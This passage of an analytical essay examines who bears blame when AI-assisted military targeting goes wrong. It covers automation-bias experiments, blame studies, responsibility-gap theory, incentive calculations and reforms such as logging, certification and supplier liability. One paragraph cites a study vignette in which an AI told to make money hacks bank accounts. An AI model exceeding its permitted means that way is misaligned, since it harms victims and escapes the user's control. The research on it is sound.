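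Chang and colleagues warn that people held accountable for how they decide tend to follow standard practice because it gives them an excuse if the outcome is bad. The Army accepted that excuse from the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. A weekly review would therefore work much better if the reviewer rechecked the target instead of only confirming that the approver had ticked every box.

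### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with only seven or ten seconds to look and without a clear view of the whole aircraft. In most of these rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

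Participants who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. Those with moderate knowledge and experience switched 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most switched 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits. People also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice round right switched less often than those who had got them all wrong.

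These figures measure how often people changed their minds, and changing your mind is sensible when the advice is right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have had little to do with trust in machines. Participants also did not have to answer for their mistakes.

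In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

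Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. It might also reflect who gets into West Point, or the three years between the surveys, during which everyone became more familiar with AI. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested.

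The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and got the same answer from the AI would count as having rejected it. The researchers say they looked at advice that contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have included the other rounds too. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis covers 516. If the advice was right in half of those, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten.

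The advice in both experiments was right only about half the time, regardless of what the researchers said about testing, so a participant who ignored it completely would have done as well as one who always followed it. Ignoring a real system that is right nine times in ten would lead to more mistakes, and these experiments can't show who would best balance following such a system's advice with questioning it.

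Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. In fact, Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly but could not identify types of aircraft.

### When the machine leaves one choice

The design of the screen can affect how responsible an approver feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as changing course in bad weather. An AI system left some participants all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

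Participants whom the AI left with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the result. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could always reject every action, but they rarely did. Even those with only one action rejected it in only about 3 per cent of decisions.

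Many targeting screens may work like the version with one option. The software proposes a target, and the approver is formally free to accept it or send it back. But approvers may not feel that they are making a decision unless the screen also offers something useful to do, such as ordering a new picture of the yard.

The participants with one option also chose correctly more often than the rest, because the AI blocked only bad actions in the first nine rounds. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between accuracy and a sense of responsibility, at least while the AI is right. It did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less, though the pilots' answers suggest they might.

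Research outside the armed forces has had similar results. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that people seemed less responsible for a racially biased decision when AI had advised them.

### Whom people blame

Awad and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about a car in which a person and software share control. In one story, a man comes round a bend on a mountain road and sees a pedestrian ahead. The brakes fail, but the other lane is empty. The researchers varied who was driving and who could override the driver. In some versions the driver made the wrong choice and the other party failed to step in. In others the driver chose correctly, but the other party overrode that choice and killed the pedestrian.

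When only one party made a mistake, participants blamed that party more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same role. The jury in the Florida Tesla case likewise put most of the fault on the driver.

The strike on the fishing shed resembles the version in which the software makes a mistake and the human fails to step in. If people judge it as they judged Hank, they will blame the software less because the approver failed to check. Attention may then move away from the developer and the keeper of the database, who both have something to explain.

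Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, told people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

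These results conflict less than they seem to. In both stories the machine makes the harmful choice. The user who asked for money gave an innocent instruction, and nobody approves the autonomous weapon's particular attack. A person who approves a wrong target has made a visible mistake, so Awad and colleagues' version with two mistakes is a better guide for that case.

Participants could give the machine a high blame rating because the questionnaire asked them to rate it, but a military board cannot discipline software. The board could shift that blame to the people who built and bought the system, leave it with the approver, or assign it to no one. The experiments do not show which of these outcomes people would accept.

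### Following the advice or overriding it

An officer who doubts the machine has to consider what will happen if they are wrong. Medical researchers have tested this fairly directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommends either standard or unusual care, a doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed.

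*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In this version, a woman with ovarian cancer gets worse after her doctor gives her a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The physicians imagined themselves as medical experts, and the other participants imagined themselves as jurors. They all rated from 1 to 7 whether another reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table shows their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

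| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI advised against | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI advised against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For either dose, participants rated the doctor as more reasonable after following the AI than after overriding it. Among Americans, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses. Some of the differences among Germans are small enough to be due to chance, but all are in the same direction. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose.

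When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted its advice were rated about the same as those who rejected it and followed ordinary practice. The researchers conclude that fear of being sued need not stop doctors from using AI.

In targeting, the closest equivalent to standard care is probably the official database. In the shed case, the software and the database agreed, so an officer who rejected the target would have been in the same position as the doctor with the lowest rating. If boats from the shed had later sunk a friendly ship, a board would have seen that the officer had overruled two official sources on the evidence of fish crates.

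Other evidence suggests that humans in particular risk blame when they override a decision to strike. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) described a missile strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. Superiors had approved the strike, but the final decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. Most participants thought the strike should go ahead. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling it than for launching it, but did not judge the machines this way. The researchers think people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which helps to justify launching the missile and makes refusing harder to justify.

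Awad and colleagues' results also support caution about overriding a machine. A person who overrides a correct machine has made the only mistake and has nobody to share the blame with, whereas a person who fails to correct a machine's mistake can at least blame the machine too.

Psychologists have often found that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, even when the result is the same. Holding fire is usually a form of inaction, so an officer who overrides a recommendation to attack should be blamed less. The scenario with the child in the compound did not show that effect, perhaps because the order had already been approved and cancelling it was the unusual choice.

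The risk to an officer's career would also depend on whether anyone discovers the mistake. Everyone will know within minutes if an air-defence officer dismisses a real missile, but probably nobody will notice if an officer wrongly removes a naval depot from a list of 1,000 targets. Overriding the machine is therefore likely to feel much more dangerous at a Patriot console than in a planning office, although planners have more time to check.

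The medical effects are modest. A gap of 0.42 on a seven-point scale is about a quarter of the usual spread between individual answers, and most groups of participants rated even the doctor who rejected the machine's advice well above the midpoint. These results give an officer some reason to expect that following the machine would offer protection, but not enough to predict the outcome of any particular inquiry.

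### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Students in the flight simulator could check the machine easily, by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. The officer with the shed's folder would have had to ask another agency for a new picture, wait for it, and explain to a superior why the list was late. Accountability that is enough to make a student look at a gauge may not be enough to make an officer request a new picture.

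Machines in experiments also fail far more often than most armed forces would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If software is wrong about one target in 1,000, a session of 100 decisions has about a 10 per cent chance of including a mistake. Researchers would need weeks of each volunteer's time to see how people behave after the machine has been right 500 times in a row.

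The penalties are hard to compare as well. A student faced an awkward conversation, while an officer may lose a command. A heavier penalty could make an officer check more carefully. It could also make the officer approve whatever the machine recommends, because that is easier to defend, or delay until a real missile lands. Researchers can't test this by threatening volunteers' careers, because ethics committees would rightly forbid it.

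Researchers in the blame experiments tell participants who made the mistake, but investigators seldom know this. Captain Wang's court-martial, for example, never settled what his screen had shown. Military boards also consist of officers, who may judge a colleague differently than the public would. In all four stories, the German physicians rated the doctor higher than German adults did, perhaps out of professional sympathy or because they better understand how often careful treatment fails.

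Armed forces could run a more realistic test. During exercises, they could add known false targets to the lists that real staff review on their usual software. They could tell some teams they will answer for accuracy and others for speed, and use the software's logs to see who opened the pictures. They could then have promotion boards assess fictional officers who followed or overrode the machine, with the outcome hidden from half of the boards. The staff would still know that nobody could die, but they would have their normal workload and the same colleagues and superiors as in war.

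## Whether the present allocation of blame rewards careful oversight

An officer who spends ten more minutes checking a target folder immediately faces a late list and an impatient superior. The check benefits the officer's career only if it prevents a mistake that somebody would otherwise have discovered, traced to that officer and punished. All three have rarely happened after mistaken attacks, so the incentive to check is probably weak. The incentive also depends on whom people blame when an attack goes wrong, and the main theories about that are the responsibility gap, the moral crumple zone and the problem of many hands.

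### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible if the machine behaves as the manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This arrangement no longer works when a machine keeps learning while in use, because neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. It would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, who could not have foreseen this.

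In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to autonomous weapons. The programmers may have warned buyers about the weapon's limits, and cannot foresee what it will learn. The more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

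Matthias rejects human approval as a solution to the problem for software that diagnoses cancer, because nobody would need the software if an expert were available to check every result. Sparrow accepts that human approval helps for now, but points out that the problem returns when a fighter pilot fires at an icon that software has marked as an enemy. A Patriot operator is in much the same position.

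If the theory is right, investigators should find nobody who could have foreseen or prevented the error. Finding such a person counts against the theory, even if nobody punishes them. So far, the theory fits the cases badly. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, and an analyst had reportedly noted the school in Minab seven years before the strike. Nobody was punished over the Vincennes, but that was because senior officers chose to excuse the crew. The theory may fit future cases better as armed forces rely more on language models, whose mistakes are harder to anticipate.

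Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that whoever starts the machine makes the last relevant human decision, so it is fair to blame a commander who activates a weapon that kills the wrong person. This argument proves too much, because it would also make it fair to blame the crew that fired the missile at the fishing shed. Nobody would have died if they hadn't pressed the button, but all they had was a set of coordinates.

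Others disagree about whether a gap would matter. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes a more optimistic view than Matthias and Sparrow. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. People's belief in the gap may be enough to affect an approver's incentives. Officers have little to gain from looking for problems if they expect an inquiry to conclude that nobody could have known about them.

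### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a machine and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news coverage focused on operators who had shut off cooling pumps, although their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank.

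Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Much of the American coverage blamed them, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

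Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame for a system's failure mainly after accidents that get immediate publicity.

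The theory predicts that people will blame the operator and excuse the equipment. It would count against the theory if they excused both or blamed someone more senior. One of Elish's examples has since turned out as predicted. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

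The military record is mixed. Captain Wang was the only person to stand trial over the Black Hawk shootdown, and Iran gave by far its longest sentence to the commander of the missile launcher. But the US military excused the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Military operators have an advantage over Uber's driver because the officers who judge them have done similar work and belong to the organisation that trained them. Elish writes mainly about public perceptions, and the public can continue to blame someone after an official inquiry has cleared them.

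### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. We would therefore expect inquiries to list many causes but few culprits, and any punishments to be light. The eight factors behind the loss of the Tornado fit this well, as does the long chain of analysts and reviewers at Minab.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, warns that blaming people who could not have prevented a disaster is unfair and weakens everyone's incentive to act responsibly. But Thompson rejects several common excuses, including "someone else would have done it," which would excuse every official if it excused one. Executives also cannot plead ignorance if they should have known that such mistakes were likely, for instance because they had pressed staff to finish quickly. The same reasoning would apply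 to a commander who sets a limit of 20 seconds per target.

The theory would be wrong about a case in which investigators found the few people whose mistakes mattered most and those people's superiors punished them. This happened after an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, but an officer had used an unreliable method to locate the agency. Official databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. It also praised an employee who had raised doubts before the attack.

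Nobody blamed the aircrew, so the case is not an example of a moral crumple zone either. It shows that an agency can trace a wrong target to the people who prepared it, at least when the victims' government is powerful enough to insist on an explanation.

### What an approver gains by checking

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that incentives are one of the main reasons why human approval of targets often means so little. They go beyond the public evidence when they say it appears increasingly certain that Claude identified the Minab school, but their broader point can be expressed as a simple calculation. A more careful check is in the approver's own interest if

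*d* × *t* × *S* > *C*

Here *d* is how much the check reduces the chance of approving a wrong target, and *t* is the chance that someone discovers such an error and traces it to the approver. *S* is how much the resulting sanction harms the approver, and *C* is how much the delay harms the approver.

The figures in this example are invented. As in the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong, and reviewing each one for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds reduces wrong approvals from nine per hundred proposals to three, so *d* is 0.06. One error in 500 is traced to the approver. A reprimand costs the approver $100,000 in lost promotion, and each delay costs the equivalent of $30 in displeased superiors and late nights.

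| Situation | Chance of tracing | Sanction | Expected gain from checking | Cost of delay | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 500 | $100,000 | $12 | $30 | No |
| Better tracing | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $60 | $30 | Yes |
| Harsher sanction | 1 in 500 | $500,000 | $60 | $30 | Yes |
| Quiet week | 1 in 500 | $100,000 | $12 | $5 | Yes |
| First days of a war, with better tracing | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $60 | $200 | No |
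| Software wrong only 1 per cent of the time | 1 in 500 | $100,000 | $1.20 | $30 | No |

In the last row, better software makes errors ten times rarer, so the approver gains only a tenth as much from looking for them, even though each remaining error kills just as many people.

Better tracing and harsher punishment have the same effect in the table, but in practice better tracing would probably work better. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Careless approval is not ordinary crime, but officers probably also find it easy to ignore a severe punishment they have never seen anyone receive.

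The problem of many hands weakens the incentive further. If ten people share the blame equally, each expects to gain $1.20 from a check in the starting case, while the delay still costs each $30. Each may also assume that the others have already checked.

Checking can even increase an approver's expected punishment. The careful approver in this example makes a third as many mistakes as the hasty one. But if the log shows that the careful approver opened a picture of fish crates and approved the target anyway, a court may treat that as recklessness. If the penalty for such a mistake is more than three times the penalty for the hasty approver's, the careful approver is worse off on average.

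The calculation shows only whether the organisation's incentives encourage officers to check. It leaves out conscience. Many officers would check, regardless of the effect on their careers, because they do not want to kill civilians.

### The commander and the supplier

A commander who allows ten minutes per target instead of 20 seconds prevents 60 wrong attacks on a list of 1,000. Suppose each wrong attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading an inquiry to blame the commander's deadline, which would cost the commander $1 million in rank, pension and later work. The slower review then saves the commander about $6,000 in expected losses. But if missing the deadline reduces the chance of a promotion worth $1 million by five percentage points, the commander's expected loss is $50,000. Inquiries would have to blame deadlines more than eight times as often before the commander gained financially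 from the slower review.

The commander also controls how much delay hurts the approver. In the table, a chance of tracing high enough to make an approver careful in normal times is too low once headquarters demands a full list for the first night. Punishing approvers more often would achieve little if commanders could cancel the effect by shortening the deadline.

Suppose that testing the software on local buildings would cost the supplier $2 million and prevent 60 wrong attacks. If each wrong attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing the supplier a contract worth $100 million in profit, the tests are worth only $600,000 to it. If families also had a 1 per cent chance of winning $8 million from the supplier after each wrong attack, the tests would save it another $4.8 million and easily be worth paying for. *Koohi*, the American ruling on Iran Air Flight 655, leaves families almost no chance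 of winning when the military uses the software in combat.

### Holding fire and firing wrongly

An approver can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real threat. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian ship or a tanker, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not fire in defence. Investigators recommended courts-martial for the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons at the time, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. The Navy instead gave both men letters of reprimand, and they left the service.

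Fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the Vincennes shot down an airliner in the same waters, and nobody was punished. Any captain in the Gulf in 1988 would have known that Brindel, the Stark's captain, had lost his command. The Navy had also made it clear after the attack that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first.

A captain who cared only about avoiding punishment would fire if the expected penalty for holding fire was greater than the expected penalty for firing. Each expected penalty is the penalty for being wrong multiplied by the chance of being wrong. With equal penalties, the captain would fire if the aircraft was more likely than not to be hostile. If the penalty for wrongly holding fire was nine times as heavy, the captain would fire at anything more than a 10 per cent chance that the aircraft was hostile. If there was no penalty for wrongly firing,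 the captain would fire on almost any suspicion. The fear of being killed already gives captains a reason to fire, so the Navy had little need to penalise holding fire as well.

The Stark and the Vincennes are only one pair of cases, and they differ in other ways. The Stark's officers failed to prepare their ship's defences, which is different from considering the evidence and deciding not to shoot. The dead on the Stark were also American sailors, whereas those on the airliner were foreign civilians. The Navy may punish mistakes that harm its own people, which would also explain why investigators harshly criticised the captain of the Gettysburg for firing. But the Patriot crews killed an American pilot and apparently went unpunished, while the military took action against 16 people after the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The Stark and the Vincennes are good evidence of the incentives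 captains in the Gulf faced in 1988, but they only weakly support a general rule.

In a planning office, few people would notice if a real target were missing from a long list. The pressure to approve comes instead from the deadline, which superiors can relax without putting a ship in danger.

### Whether harsher punishment would help

Punishment can discourage people from reporting mistakes. In 2001 Denmark allowed air traffic controllers to report their own errors in confidence and without punishment, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers must have left nearly all their errors unreported before the change, since they had almost certainly not become that much more careless.

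If an armed force punished every wrong approval, its staff might stop reporting near misses, such as when someone removed a school from the target list an hour before the strike. Approvers might also follow the machine more closely, since people in experiments judged doctors less harshly for harm if the doctors had followed an AI system's advice than if they had rejected it.

But an inquiry that avoids blaming anyone may also teach very little. Thompson criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that naming people would have destroyed the commission's credibility. The commission instead described a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without specifying who had failed to share it. An official who wants to redesign a job needs to know what the person in it decided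 and what alternatives they had. Thompson adds that investigators can establish this without publishing names or punishing anyone.

An armed force could reconcile the two arguments by protecting people who report near misses while still disciplining people for serious carelessness that killed someone. The Danish rule protected people who reported incidents in which nobody was hurt, but it did not cover accidents. The military's safety investigations already promise witnesses confidentiality, but usually only after something has gone badly wrong.

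### Logs, data owners and independent investigators

Several proposed reforms would increase the chance of tracing a mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and drones in emergencies, proposes logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that the AI system should create the log as it acts, because it can invent an explanation afterwards.

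Recordings do not necessarily make people more careful. In the largest randomised trial of police body cameras, in Washington, D.C., researchers gave cameras to about half of more than 2,000 officers and found no clear effect on the use of force or on complaints. The tapes from the Vincennes showed in great detail what happened, but nobody was punished. Logs raise the chance of tracing an error, but this does little to encourage care if the penalty is close to zero. Approvers could also learn to open every picture without looking at it.

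Naming an owner for each part of the target database would help with errors like the one at Minab. Thompson proposes appointing specific people to monitor how an organisation works and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they do not. In targeting, one person would be responsible for rechecking the entries for a region by a certain date. Stale entries would be much easier to trace, and regular checks would leave fewer wrong targets for the approver to catch. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, warns that armed forces that adopt AI may end up with unmanageable administrative complexity. An owner without enough staff or the authority to delete an entry would only be another person to blame.

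The Belgrade bombing offers some indirect evidence that even well-publicised punishment does not keep records current if nobody has the job of checking them regularly. The CIA punished seven people over the bombing, yet almost 26 years later the United States apparently attacked a school because of an outdated database entry. However, the CIA does not run the military's database, so the punishments may have had little effect on the people who do.

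Independent investigators are more likely to follow a mistake up the chain of command. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to review the case. In his 2009 report, he criticised ten people by name, including senior officers and employees of the contractors BAE Systems and QinetiQ, for decisions made years before the crash. Britain then created a new authority to regulate military aviation. None of the inquiries into the Vincennes or the Patriots publicly blamed anyone so far removed from operating the weapons.

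Outside investigators may not understand the system, and experts who do often come from the organisation they are investigating. Thompson describes a similar difficulty before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when one regulatory agency was supposed both to promote oil drilling and to make it safe. The government later split the agency. An armed force could likewise separate the office that investigates targeting errors from the office that promotes AI.

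### Certification before fielding

Certification would reduce the number of wrong targets that reach the approver. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed that Congress require suppliers to show that an AI system is robust and explainable before they win a contract. A standard document would list the system's training data and the known ways it fails, so nobody who fielded the system could claim not to have known about a listed fault.

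The US Navy has had great success with strict certification of its submarines. It lost 16 submarines in accidents between 1915 and 1963, the last of them USS Thresher, with 129 people on board. It then introduced SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof that each part keeping the sea out meets its standard. The only submarine lost since, USS Scorpion in 1968, was not certified. Other improvements may have contributed to this large drop in losses.

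The Nimrod too had a kind of safety certificate, a formal safety case prepared by BAE Systems, but Haddon-Cave found that careless work on it had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Certification therefore depends on inspectors who look at the real equipment and can refuse to approve it. A classifier is also harder to certify than a pipe, because its accuracy can fall when the terrain changes. According to ARI, developers had trained Maven on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it needed new images before it was useful in Ukraine. Testing the software also would not have found the old database entry at Minab.

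### Minimum review times and mandatory pauses

ARI also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks. Drawing partly on research on drivers looking at traffic, it argues that people need at least about three seconds to understand a situation and gain little after about seven. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. The rule might therefore exempt Patriot and Aegis, and would not affect a planner who already has 20 seconds. A minimum of several minutes for planned targets would do much more, because no commander could then save time by telling approvers to hurry.

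In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that if there is credible evidence of serious harm to civilians, the military should have to pause its use of the system in similar missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and the approval process, and publicly explain the system's role. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps develop targets, but would not require a pause.

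Pausing use of the system after a deadly mistake would discourage commanders from rushing reviews to hit more targets, because they would risk losing the system for days and hitting fewer. But it would also give them a strong reason to dispute evidence of civilian deaths, so someone outside the chain of command would have to decide when to impose a pause. In air defence, a pause could leave troops exposed to missiles, a risk the Air Force accepted in 2003 when it took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire.

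The war in Afghanistan provides some evidence that slowing down saves lives. In July 2009 the American commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, ordered his forces to limit air strikes on homes where civilians might be present. The United Nations mission counted 359 civilians killed in air attacks that year, down from 552 in 2008, although the number of foreign troops had risen. The order cannot explain the whole fall, because it covered only half of the year and commanders had already tightened the rules before then. The order also restricted attacks in general, while Hudson's rule would suspend one system.

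### Making suppliers pay

Liability would give suppliers a sanction to fear. Congress could let families sue when a company had hidden a known fault or skipped a required test, without opening every military decision to a lawsuit. A scheme like Crootof's war torts, under which the state pays whether or not anyone was careless, could go further by letting the government recover part of the money from the supplier. The European Commission has recently moved the other way, withdrawing its proposed directive on AI liability, as Medsker and Virmani note.

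Evidence from small aircraft suggests that holding manufacturers liable can make users less careful. In 1994 Congress largely ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14 per cent once its manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay, for instance by flying less at night. If Palantir had to pay for every wrong target, commanders might similarly feel less need to check its software.

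The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot risks dying in the crash and a commander choosing targets usually does not. Manufacturers also could no longer change the design of old planes, whereas a software company can correct a fault in every copy within days. Liability is therefore more likely to improve military software than it was to improve old aircraft, provided the military tells the supplier about mistakes and the supplier pays only for its share of the harm.
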